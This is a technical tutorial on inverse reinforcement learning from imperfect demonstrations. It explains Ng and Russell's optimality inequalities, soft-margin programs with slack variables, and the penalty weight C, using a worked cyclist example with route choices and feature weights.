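# Margins and slack variables in inverse reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations

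## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal of a person or system, called the demonstrator, from its behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that scores each situation with a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

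In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue for inferring rewards from behaviour because designers struggle to write a reward by hand when a task has several competing aims, and because a reward often still applies after a small change in the environment makes copied behaviour useless. Their best-known example is helicopter flight, where researchers used recordings to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

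An early and influential formulation, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

### The decision process

A woman cycles home from work and passes two junctions. At each, she can take the canal path or the main road. Either route from the first junction leads to the second, and either route from the second leads home.

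The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process. Its states are the places she can be: a junction, a stretch of path, a stretch of road, or home. Its actions are her choices: "path" or "road" at a junction, and "ride on" everywhere else. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. If the gate to the path at each junction is locked one evening in ten, choosing "path" puts her on the path with probability 0.9 and on the road with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there.

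Each state s carries a reward R(s). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future: with γ = 0.9, a reward three steps ahead counts for 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of its face value. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its value V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards:

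Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Real problems have too many states to infer a separate reward for each, so researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the features φ are known and the reward weights w must be inferred. One feature might mark the stretches that run along the canal, and another the stretches that climb. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward of this form. Values are then linear in w too, so the difference in value between two actions is w·Δ, where the feature difference Δ is the expected discounted feature totals after one action minus those after the other.

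With the canal feature alone, the cyclist's Δ depends only on the next stretch, because everything after it is the same whichever way she turns. Choosing "path" rather than "road" gains her a canal stretch with probability 0.9, one step ahead, at a discount of 0.9. So Δ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at each junction, and "path" is better than "road" by 0.81w.

### The condition for optimality

The inverse problem is to find a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, given the states, actions, transitions, discount factor, and either the policy itself or a record of it. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe the data as "observed, optimal behavior".

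Their condition comes from testing whether the value rises when the action in one state is changed and the demonstrated policy is followed afterwards. If no single change raises the value, no combination of changes does either. When a rival policy departs from the demonstrated one for several steps, its last departure is a single change, so undoing it loses nothing. The departure before it then becomes the last and can be undone in the same way, and so on until none remain. Discounting makes the very distant future negligible.

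The test is Q(s,a*) ≥ Q(s,a) for every state s and every alternative a, where a* is the demonstrated action in s. The reward R(s) appears on both sides and cancels, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show step by step. The cyclist is already at the junction whichever action she takes, so the test compares only the expected value of the next state under the two actions.

Matrices put all the comparisons on one line. Let P* hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrated actions, one row per state, and let P_a hold them for an agent who takes action a everywhere. The value of the demonstrated policy satisfies V = R + γP*V, and therefore V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where the inverse exists because γ is below 1. Substituting gives Ng and Russell's condition:

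(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a, in every state.

R is the only unknown here, and it enters linearly. A problem with m states and k actions yields m(k − 1) linear inequalities, which a computer can handle even when m is large. The feasible reward set consists of all rewards that satisfy these inequalities.

### The zero reward, and how to avoid it

That set is never empty, because it always contains the uninformative zero reward. If every state has reward zero, every policy has value zero, so any demonstrated policy is at least as good as every other. Any constant reward also explains any behaviour, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, because the agent collects the same amount wherever it goes.

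Normalising rewards does not rule out all degenerate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a common normalisation in which rewards are non-negative and sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant one. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) objects on practical grounds that such degenerate rewards, though feasible, do not distinguish the demonstrated policy from any other.

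Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing within the set. They preferred the reward that separates the demonstrated action most sharply from its closest competitor, and among such rewards the smaller and simpler one. In symbols, the program maximises

Σ [Q(s,a*) − the largest Q(s,a) among the alternatives] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

with both sums running over the states, subject to the optimality inequalities and to a bound |R(s)| ≤ R_max. (The original uses next-state values in place of Q, which changes the first sum only by the constant factor γ.) This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The "largest" inside the sum looks awkward, but one extra variable per state removes it: require the variable to be no greater than the gap to each alternative, and maximise the variable.

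The bound is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every gap, so the objective could otherwise grow without limit. λ controls how strongly the objective penalises the size of the reward. A penalty on absolute values tends to push small entries to exactly zero, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the resulting reward is non-zero in only a few states.

To see the effect of λ, suppose the cyclist takes the path at both junctions and the penalty applies to the single weight w. The gaps add up to 1.62w, so the program maximises 1.62w − λ|w| with w ≥ 0. The best w is the largest one the bound allows if λ is below 1.62, and zero if λ is above it. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that the zero reward is a solution again once λ reaches it. They recommend searching for a λ just below the threshold, which yields the simplest nonzero reward.

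In the same example, a rider who mildly prefers the canal and one who adores it make the same choices, so the program assigns both the maximum weight. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the preference for large gaps as a heuristic, and the behaviour does not guarantee that the true reward has the largest gaps. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework* uses a different selection rule, which maximises the difference in reward between the demonstrator and a sample of deliberately worse trajectories. In its experiments, a small number of those trajectories was enough to obtain a non-degenerate reward.

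The original program works well when the demonstrator is optimal. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They set λ = 2 and gave the program the optimal action for every state, which made the test favourable. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, compared with about zero for a random reward. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

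### What one mistake does

Suppose the cyclist takes the path at the first junction, as she prefers, but is distracted and misses the turning at the second. Under strict optimality, both choices are treated as deliberate. The first junction gives 0.81w ≥ 0, so w cannot be negative. At the second, the demonstrated action is "road", which gives −0.81w ≥ 0, so w cannot be positive. The inferred reward must therefore have w = 0, which does not distinguish canals from roads. No setting of λ can change this, because λ only ranks the rewards that satisfy the inequalities.

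More good data does not help. If she chose the path at ninety-nine of a hundred junctions, the remaining one would still force w to zero.

Requiring each demonstrated action to beat the alternatives by a fixed margin rules out the zero reward. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) does this with a small positive number ε. This works well when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. For the distracted cyclist, the program returns a useless zero reward without the margin and has no solution with it. If the margin is 1, for example, the first junction requires w ≥ 1.23 and the second requires w ≤ −1.23.

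*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a geometric version of the same fact. Each comparison between a demonstrated action and an alternative is represented as a point in space. A non-zero reward can explain the policy if and only if there is a flat surface through the origin with all the points on it or on one side of it. With one feature, the space is a line and the surface is just the origin. The cyclist's points, 0.81 and −0.81, are on opposite sides of the origin, so no non-zero reward can explain the cyclist's policy.

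Extra features can remove the contradiction by fitting the mistake. Suppose the second stretch of canal path climbs, and add a feature for climbing with weight w₂. The second junction now requires only that w₁ + w₂ be zero or less. Weights of 1 for the canal and −2 for the climb satisfy both junctions, and weights of 1.24 and −2.48 satisfy them with a margin of 1. The learned reward now penalises climbing heavily, although the demonstrator only missed a turning. A reward with a separate number for every state can fit mistakes even more freely. A mistake can therefore collapse the reward to zero, which is easy to notice, or produce a wrong reward like this one, which is harder to notice.

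Collapse does happen with realistic data. Zhu and colleagues consider animals and people who pursue a series of subgoals, so that actions which make sense at one moment conflict with actions at another. They write that the original program is likely to return r = 0 on such data. This is more exact than their introduction, which calls the program infeasible, because the zero reward always satisfies the inequalities. To avoid the problem, they cut the record into pieces, one per subgoal, and infer a reward for each. They illustrate the method with a simulated snake chasing a target that jumps to a new place whenever the snake reaches it, and they supply the times of the jumps. The method handles changing goals, but it does not handle mistakes within a single piece, where the inequalities are as strict as before.

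### An early softening

According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important problem for further research. Their paper contains a partial answer in its algorithms for large state spaces and for demonstrators known only through sampled trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions).

The trajectory algorithm compares whole policies from a starting state s₀. It begins with one randomly generated policy to compare with the demonstrator's. It estimates the value of each policy, including the demonstrator's, by averaging over many trials, then chooses the reward weights, within a bound, that most favour the demonstrator's policy. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set, and repeats.

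The algorithm softens the optimality requirement through the way it scores each comparison. Let x be the demonstrator's value minus a competitor's. If x is positive, the score is x. If x is negative, the comparison violates optimality, and the algorithm multiplies x by a factor κ greater than 1. The algorithm chooses the weights that maximise the sum of these scores, and no inequality rules any weight out. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on the paper, explains that the version for continuous states uses a soft penalty because there may be no reward of the assumed linear form that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. A demonstrator's mistake or sampling error in the estimated values creates the same situation, and the penalty can tolerate these too.

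Weighting violations more heavily than successes, by a factor κ > 1, also keeps the problem easy to solve. The score of a comparison is then the smaller of x and κx, and a linear program can maximise a sum of such scores. If κ were below 1, the score would be the larger of the two, and the problem would no longer be a linear program.

Even with this change, the distracted cyclist's one slip in two choices is enough to make the algorithm return a weight of zero. Suppose κ = 2, w is limited to between −1 and 1, and the first competitor always chooses the road. The demonstrator beats it by 0.81w, so the algorithm sets w = 1. The best policy for w = 1 always chooses the path, and it beats the demonstrator by 0.66w, the discounted value of the stretch she missed. With both competitors in the sum, a positive w scores 0.81w − 1.31w, which is negative. A negative w also scores below zero, so the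 weight returns to zero.

The result is different on a longer ride. Suppose she passes five junctions and misses one turning, and, for simplicity, that each choice is worth 0.81w. She beats the rider who always takes the road by 3.24w and loses to the rider who always takes the path by 0.81w. The total is 3.24w − 1.62w, which is positive, so the algorithm returns w = 1. Requiring strict optimality would have forced the weight to zero on the same evidence. In this setting, the algorithm returns a positive weight whenever the ratio of correct choices to slips exceeds κ.

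The device is crude because one factor applies to every violation and the outcome depends on which competitors the loop generates. If it generated several near-copies of the same better policy, the same slip would be counted several times. Parr judges the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. Another line of work replaces optimality with a probability model of a noisily rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called one such method the most popular formulation at the time. The margin methods instead kept the inequalities. In the form that *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents as a soft-margin version of Ng and Russell's idea, each state-action pair has its own slack variable, a non-negative number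 that measures how far the demonstrated choice falls short.

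## Writing the constraints with margins and slack variables

The soft-margin program keeps Ng and Russell's comparison between the demonstrated action and each alternative. It requires the demonstrated action to score higher by a margin but allows any comparison to fall short for a penalty, so one mistake no longer determines the solution.

### Building the program

The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* assumes a finite decision process with known transition probabilities and a demonstrator who takes one known action π(s) in each state s. The reward r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) may depend on the action as well as the state, so taking a turning can have its own reward, separate from that of the place it leads to. The unknowns are the reward weights w, the values V(s) of the demonstrated policy, and a slack variable ξ(s,a) for each state s and each action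 a other than π(s).

One set of constraints computes the values. In every state,

V(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′).

This is the Bellman equation for the demonstrated policy: the value of a state is the reward for the action taken there plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The other set compares actions. The value of an alternative a is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), and for every alternative in every state the program requires

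V(s) ≥ Q(s,a) + 1 − ξ(s,a), with ξ(s,a) ≥ 0.

Among all the weights, values and slacks that meet these conditions, the program picks the ones that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ(s,a),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the penalty weight C is the price of a unit of slack.

The margin of 1 only sets the scale of the reward. Doubling the weights doubles every difference in value, so any other positive margin would give the same reward on a different scale, once C changed to match. With the margin fixed, the first term of the objective favours the smallest weights that achieve it, which are also the weights with the widest margin for their size. Lanza and Parashar (2021), in *Do Support Vector Machines Play a Role in Stratifying Patient Population*, use the same step for classification, where the gap between two groups of points is 2/‖w‖, so widening it means shrinking ‖w‖.

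### Why the program is easy to solve

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If no small step from a point lowers a convex function, no large step does either. The objective here is convex because it adds a sum of squares to a weighted sum of slacks. The constraints are linear because γ, the transition probabilities and the features are known, and the unknowns w, V and ξ never multiply one another. The problem is therefore a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves. For example, a grid of 256 states with four actions in each gives 256 Bellman equations and 768 margin constraints.

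The program also has a solution for any data, because setting every weight and value to zero and every slack to 1 satisfies all the constraints. The squared term makes the optimal w unique, and w determines the values and the slacks.

The values can drop out of the program altogether. Since the Bellman equation makes V linear in w, each margin constraint reduces to w·Δ(s,a) ≥ 1 − ξ(s,a), where Δ(s,a) is the feature difference between the demonstrated action and the alternative, with the demonstrator's own policy followed after both. The least slack that satisfies this is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − w·Δ), and the whole program becomes

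minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − w·Δ(s,a)).

For the cyclist who takes the canal path at one junction and misses it at the other, the feature differences are 0.81 and −0.81. The two slacks add up to 2 for any w between −1.23 and 1.23, and to more outside that range, so the first term decides and the program returns w = 0. With one choice each way, that is a fair answer. On the longer ride, with four correct turnings and one slip, the total slack is

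4 × max(0, 1 − 0.81w) + max(0, 1 + 0.81w).

As w rises from zero, the total slack of the four correct choices falls four times as fast as the slip's slack grows. With C = 1, the net drop in slack outweighs the growth of ½w² until w reaches 1.23, where the four correct choices meet the margin exactly.

Ng and Russell's softened algorithm generates competitors in a loop, whereas here the comparisons come from the record and the list of available actions. There is also no extra credit for exceeding the margin, so a very large advantage in an easy choice cannot offset violations elsewhere.

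### Reading a slack variable

If the slack ξ is 0, the demonstrated action is better than the alternative by at least 1 under the inferred reward. If ξ is between 0 and 1, the demonstrated action is better by only 1 − ξ. If ξ is 1, the two actions tie, and if ξ is above 1, the alternative is better by ξ − 1. On the five-junction ride, the missed turning has a slack of 2, so under the inferred reward the canal path would have been worth 1 more than the road she took.

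Lanza and Parashar interpret slack the same way in classification, where a slack above 1 means that a point is on the wrong side of the boundary. The number of positive slacks is therefore a poor count of mistakes, since many may belong to correct choices with small margins.

Some slacks carry no information about the demonstrator. If two actions have identical rewards and lead to the same states with the same probabilities, Δ is zero and the slack is 1 for any weights. The constraint comparing them therefore adds a constant to the objective and does not affect w.

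### Where slack comes from, and why the program adds it up

This use of margins and slack variables comes from support vector machines, which classify points by finding a flat surface that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. The early versions worked only when some surface separated the groups without error. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) introduced slack variables in *Support-Vector Networks* to handle groups that no such surface could separate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the points are the feature differences Δ, and the surface always passes through the origin because two actions with equal feature totals have equal value.

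Cortes and Vapnik originally aimed to make as few errors as possible and then separate the remaining points with the widest margin. To count the errors, they raised each slack to a very small power and added the results. Zero stays zero and any positive number comes close to 1, so the sum counts the violations. Minimising that count is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time. They therefore raised the power to 1, the smallest value that keeps the problem tractable, and minimised the sum of the slacks.

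Summing the slacks gives large mistakes more influence than counting violations would. Suppose the turning the cyclist misses leads to six stretches of canal instead of one, and the alternative is a road of the same length. The feature difference for the slip becomes −3.80, while the four correct choices contribute 0.81 each, for a total of 3.24. With C = 1, the program now returns w = −0.26, so the inferred reward penalises canals even though the rider chose the canal four times out of five. Minimising the number of violations would have favoured a positive weight, because that leaves only one comparison short of the margin, while a negative weight leaves four.

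Whether −0.26 is a bad answer depends on the rider. If she passed up the long canal path on purpose, her choice there is strong evidence and should influence the answer as much as it does. The sum works well for demonstrators who take more care when more is at stake, but poorly for distracted ones, because their slips are as likely at important junctions as at trivial ones.

### When the constraints conflict

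A reward with a separate number for every state-action pair never needs slack. If each demonstrated action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0, the demonstrated policy collects 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ) in every state. A single departure from the policy earns 0 immediately and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, which is exactly 1 less in total. Every margin constraint therefore holds with zero slack, for any deterministic policy and any transition probabilities. If the demonstrator walks into walls, the inferred reward can favor walking into walls, so zero slack is weak evidence of competence when the reward is this flexible.

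Limited features create conflict by linking decisions to one another, as the single canal weight does for the cyclist's two junctions.

Rewards that depend only on the state can create conflicting constraints even when each state has its own reward value. The immediate reward cancels when two actions in the same state are compared, so the actions differ only in where they lead. Suppose the cyclist's office has a north gate and a south gate, and each opens onto a fork from which she can reach the same bridge or the same tunnel. She takes the bridge from the north gate and the tunnel from the south gate. Her first choice requires the bridge to have a higher value than the tunnel and her second requires the opposite, so the two slacks add up to at least 2 under every such reward. Giving each turn at each fork its own reward would remove the conflict.

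When a demonstrator takes different actions in the same state, no reward can satisfy the margin constraints for both without slack. The program as written allows only one action per state, so a record in which the action varies needs a separate set of constraints for each recorded decision. In each set, Q(s,a) for the action taken on that occasion replaces V(s), and later values are computed from the mix of actions observed. If the cyclist turns left on Monday and right on Tuesday at the same junction, one constraint requires left to lead right by 1 and the other requires the reverse, so the slacks again add up to at least 2. The conflict may come from a slip, or from something the states leave out, such as rain on Tuesday.

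The same problem arises in the wider field of inverse optimization, where researchers infer an objective from decisions. In their survey *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) separate "classical" methods, which require the inferred objective to make every decision exactly optimal, from "data-driven" methods, which penalise decisions for how far they fall short. They recommend data-driven methods when measurements are noisy, behaviour is inconsistent or circumstances are unobserved.

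### From slack to lost value

The slacks measure single decisions, but they also limit how much the whole demonstrated policy can lose. Let δ be the largest amount by which any alternative beats the demonstrated action, that is, the largest value of max(ξ(s,a) − 1, 0) over all states and alternatives. If every state has its constraints, then for every action a in every state s,

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≤ V(s) + δ.

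Now raise all the values by the same amount, and let U(s) = V(s) + δ/(1 − γ). Replacing V with U on the left adds γδ/(1 − γ), so the left side is at most

V(s) + δ + γδ/(1 − γ) = V(s) + δ/(1 − γ) = U(s).

U(s) is therefore at least r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′) for every action. The optimal values satisfy the same inequalities, and they are the smallest numbers that do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses this fact to define them through a linear program. The optimal value of a state is thus no greater than U(s), and

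suboptimality gap ≤ max(ξ − 1, 0)/(1 − γ), with ξ the largest slack.

Intuitively, a rival policy can gain at most δ at each step, and gaining δ at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of δ/(1 − γ). The bound is exact for a demonstrator who gives up δ at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* defines the gap as an average over starting states and multiplies it by 1 − γ, so the bound becomes δ.

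The bound is loose when mistakes are occasional. On the five-junction ride, the largest slack is 2, so with γ = 0.9 the gap is at most 1/0.1 = 10. The actual loss, measured at the missed turning, is 1 because she misses only one turning.

A small bound does not mean the inferred reward is correct. Under the zero reward, every slack equals 1, δ is zero, and the demonstrated policy is optimal because all policies are. The gap is measured under the inferred reward, and the demonstrator's loss under the true reward may be quite different.

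### Whose future to assume

The value of an action depends on what happens next, so the program needs an assumption about the demonstrator's later behaviour. The version above assumes that he keeps following his own policy, mistakes included. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* makes the same assumption, as does the account of the standard maximum-margin method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), which computes both the value of the demonstrated policy and the value of each alternative under the demonstrator's policy. The other possibility is to assume optimal behaviour from the next step onwards.

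If the demonstrator is optimal in every state, the two assumptions coincide, because his own future behaviour is optimal. They can differ only when some slack exceeds 1, meaning that he makes a mistake under the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues observe more generally that, across inverse optimisation, different ways of writing the optimality condition are often interchangeable when the fit is exact but lead to different losses when it is not.

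Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 4 now and finish, or move to a second state that offers a choice between rewards of 10 and 0. The move itself gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In his demonstrations, he takes the 4 in the first state, and he takes the 0 whenever he reaches the second.

If we value the move using his own later behaviour, it is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. Taking the 4 beats it by 4, which is more than the margin of 1, so the slack is 0. If we instead assume he acts optimally after the move, it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The constraint becomes 4 ≥ 9 + 1 − ξ, which requires a slack of 6.

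Both assumptions also produce a slack of 11 in the second state, where he takes 0 instead of 10. The assumption of an optimal future therefore counts his weakness twice, once where it occurs and once at the earlier decision that avoided it, even though taking the 4 is sensible for someone who knows he would take the 0 later.

The comparison reverses if he moves to the second state and then takes the 0. If we assume his own future, the move was worth 0 against the 4 he gave up, so it needs a slack of 5. If we assume an optimal future, the move was worth 9 against 4 and needs no slack. Assuming an optimal future is more natural for a person who planned well and slipped later. The choice between the assumptions therefore depends partly on whether the demonstrator foresees his own mistakes.

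The example also shows why the value bound needs constraints in every state. If the program had no constraints for the second state, the only remaining slack under his own future would be 0, so the formula would give a gap of 0. The true gap at the start is 5 (9 minus 4).

The optimization is easier if the constraints value an action by what the demonstrator did next rather than by what an optimal policy would do, because the optimal policy changes with the weights. Suppose a cyclist can ride straight home on the flat, or turn off to a second junction where one road climbs and the other descends. The only feature, with weight w, is +1 for the climb, −1 for the descent and 0 for the ride home. The cyclist turns off. An optimal rider would then climb if w is positive and descend if w is negative, so turning off is worth 0.9|w| after discounting, and the slack with a margin of 1 is max(0, 1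 − 0.9|w|). The slack is 0.1 at w = 1 and w = −1, but 1 at w = 0. A convex function can't be higher halfway between two points than at both of them, so the slack is not convex. In larger problems, a solver may therefore stop at a poor set of weights because every small change to them makes the objective worse.

Using her own record removes the difficulty. If she climbed at the second junction, turning off is worth 0.9w and the slack is max(0, 1 − 0.9w), so only a positive weight explains her choice.

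A hybrid that values the demonstrated action with the demonstrator's own future, and each alternative with the best possible future, is also convex. The value of the best future is the maximum of many linear functions of w, so it is convex, and it enters the slack only with a positive sign. However, any later mistake then counts against all the good decisions that led up to it, much as it would with a single slack for the whole trajectory.

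### One slack per alternative or one per decision

The program gives each rejected alternative its own slack. Another version gives each decision a single slack, which must be large enough to cover the strongest rejected alternative. Both come from multiclass support vector machines, the first from Weston and Watkins and the second from Crammer and Singer. The value bound holds for both because it uses only the largest slack, but they can lead to different rewards when a demonstrator varies his choices.

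Suppose the cyclist can take three routes home from one junction, and takes them on 40, 30 and 30 per cent of evenings. Each route has its own feature, so the weights can set the three values freely. We leave out the term ½‖w‖², so only the average slack matters.

With one slack per decision, let the highest-valued route lead the next by g, and let p be the share of evenings on which she takes it. On those evenings the slack is at least 1 − g. On all the others it is at least 1 + g, because she has passed over a route that is better by g or more. The average is therefore at least

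p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 − 2p)g.

No share exceeds 0.4, so 1 − 2p is at least 0.2. Any lead of the top value over the second therefore raises the average slack above 1, so the two must be equal at the minimum. Lowering the third route's value by h below theirs adds at least 0.3h to the average, so it must equal the other two. The average slack is then 1, and the reward does not distinguish the routes, although the cyclist clearly favours one of them.

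With one slack per alternative, the total splits into pairs of routes. For two routes with shares p and q, where the former leads by d, the pair contributes

p × max(0, 1 − d) + q × max(0, 1 + d).

For d between −1 and 1, this equals p + q − (p − q)d. The most common route paired with either of the others contributes 0.7 − 0.1d, which is lowest at d = 1. Above 1 the contribution rises, because the slack for the larger share is already zero while the slack for the smaller share keeps growing. The two less common routes contribute 0.6 for any difference up to 1, so their values can be equal. Setting the most common route's value 1 above both of the others therefore minimises all three contributions at once. The average total is then 1.8, compared with 2 when all three values are equal.

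Statisticians study this difference under the name "consistency". A loss is consistent for classification if minimising it, given unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, always gives the highest score to the most probable class. Wang and Scott (2020), in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*, prove that one slack per alternative gives the right answer whenever one class is the most common, even without a majority, and the rest are equally common, as on the cyclist's evenings.

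With one slack per decision, the demonstrator's most probable action does need a majority. According to Wang and Scott, the Crammer–Singer loss reliably identifies the most probable class only when that class's probability exceeds one half. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) reports the same failure for the standard multiclass hinge loss, but not for the logarithmic loss used in probability models. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (2020) finds the same collapse to equal scores in a related loss that generalises the hinge to optimisation problems.

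One slack per alternative is better in this respect, but it is not consistent in general. Change the shares to 45, 40 and 15 per cent. Each pair on its own would put the more common route ahead by exactly 1. No set of values can do that, because if the first route leads the second by 1 and the second leads the third by 1, the first leads the third by 2. The possible compromises have these average slacks:

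| Values of the three routes | Average total slack |
|---|---|
| First ahead by 1, other two level | 1.65 |
| Each route 1 ahead of the next | 1.55 |
| First two level, third behind by 1 | 1.45 |

Minimizing the total slack leaves the 45 per cent route and the 40 per cent route tied. Wang and Scott's formulas imply that, with three actions, such a tie occurs when the most common action is chosen less than half the time and the second most common more than a third of the time. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) notes that the guarantee holds again once the distributions that break it are excluded. Even with the tie, the inferred reward ranks the third route last, whereas using one slack variable per decision would give all three routes the same value.

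*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) proposes two ways to fix inconsistent losses. One adds constraints that bound the scores, and the other truncates the hinge so that the loss stops growing once a violation is large enough. Truncating the hinge would also limit the influence of the cyclist's missed six-stretch canal path, but the loss would no longer be convex.

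Classification experiments support using one slack per alternative. Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel compared nine multiclass support vector machines in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification* (2016). Wang and Scott report that the Weston–Watkins machine gave the best overall balance of accuracy and computing time. It also kept working on noisy data in which no class had a majority, where the Crammer–Singer machine failed.

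These results apply only partly to rewards. They assume that the scores for each situation can vary freely, but reward weights link the values in one state to those in all the others. They also treat the most common answer as the right one. If a cyclist takes the worse route most evenings out of habit, a consistent loss will rank that route first.

Using one slack per alternative creates another problem in inverse reinforcement learning, because the number of actions can differ between states. A junction with ten exits contributes nine slacks to the total, while a junction with two exits contributes one. A mistake at the larger junction can therefore count up to nine times as much for the same loss of value. Dividing each state's total slack by its number of alternatives corrects for this difference, but not for near-duplicate actions. If three of the nine alternatives are lanes of the same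 road, that road still counts three times. With one slack per decision, extra lanes make no difference because only the best alternative determines the slack.

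## Setting the penalty weight

The soft-margin program minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ(s,a), so the penalty weight C controls how much the reward weights may grow to remove a unit of slack. Some papers put the coefficient on the weight term instead and minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ ξ(s,a). The two forms give the same reward when λ = 1/C. A large λ therefore favours a small reward, as it does in Ng and Russell's program.

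Software for support vector machines usually comes with a default C, and many users keep it. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues warn in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (2004) that the default often produces the least restrictive model. In their simulated classification problem, the best C was at the low end of the range for one setting of the classifier's other parameter and at the high end for another. In inverse reinforcement learning, C can also determine whether an odd choice counts as a slip or as a preference.

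### The two extremes

As C falls to zero, the optimal weights shrink to zero. With w = 0, each of the N comparisons has a slack of 1, so the objective equals CN. The optimal weights cannot give a higher value, so ½‖w‖² is at most CN.

For any positive C, however, the reward can still rank actions, because preferences depend on the ratios between the weights and not on their size. When C is small enough, every comparison falls short of the margin, and each hinge loss is simply 1 − w·Δ. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives

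w = C Σ Δ.

The weights are proportional to the sum of all the feature differences, mistakes included. Hastie and colleagues describe the same behaviour in classification. While every point is inside the margin, changing C changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction.

At the other extreme, once C is large enough, the program returns the smallest-norm weights among those with the least total slack. If some reward meets every margin constraint, that slack is zero and these weights are the hard-margin solution. A large C therefore makes the reward fit mistakes in the demonstrations as closely as the features allow. Chu, Ho and colleagues prove in *Warm Start for Parameter Selection of Linear Classifiers* that the weights stop changing at some finite C, and add in their supplement that the weights at any smaller C never have a larger norm than these final ones.

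### Five decisions and one mistake

Suppose the cyclist's reward has two features, kilometres of canal path (weight w₁) and kilometres of market street (weight w₂). Let γ = 0.5. At four junctions, she takes a turning that leads to 2 km of canal path one step later, while the alternative leads to neither feature. Each of these choices has Δ = (0.5 × 2, 0) = (1, 0).

At a fifth junction, she could turn straight onto 1 km of canal path. She misses the turning, and one step later her road becomes 1 km of market street. This mistake has Δ = (−1, 0.5). The program minimises

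½(w₁² + w₂²) + C[4 max(0, 1 − w₁) + max(0, 1 + w₁ − 0.5w₂)].

For small C, all five choices fall short of the margin, so w = C Σ Δ = (3C, C/2). The four correct choices reach the margin when w₁ = 1, which happens at C = 1/3.

Above C = 1/3, w₁ stays at 1. Raising it would increase the mistake's slack without reducing any other. Lowering it slightly would add 4C per unit to the objective and subtract only C + 1, which is less than 4C. The terms in w₂ are ½w₂² − 0.5Cw₂, which are lowest at w₂ = C/2. The mistake's slack is then 2 − C/4, which reaches zero at C = 8. For any larger C, the program returns the hard-margin solution, w = (1, 4).

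| C | w₁ (canal) | w₂ (market street) | Slack of each correct choice | Slack of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.275 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 1.917 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake's slack first rises from 1.275 to 1.917, but only because the whole reward is growing; a kilometre of market street stays worth one sixth of a kilometre of canal. The slack then falls to zero, entirely because w₂, the weight on market street, grows. None of the correct choices involves market street, so the only evidence for this weight is a missed turning.

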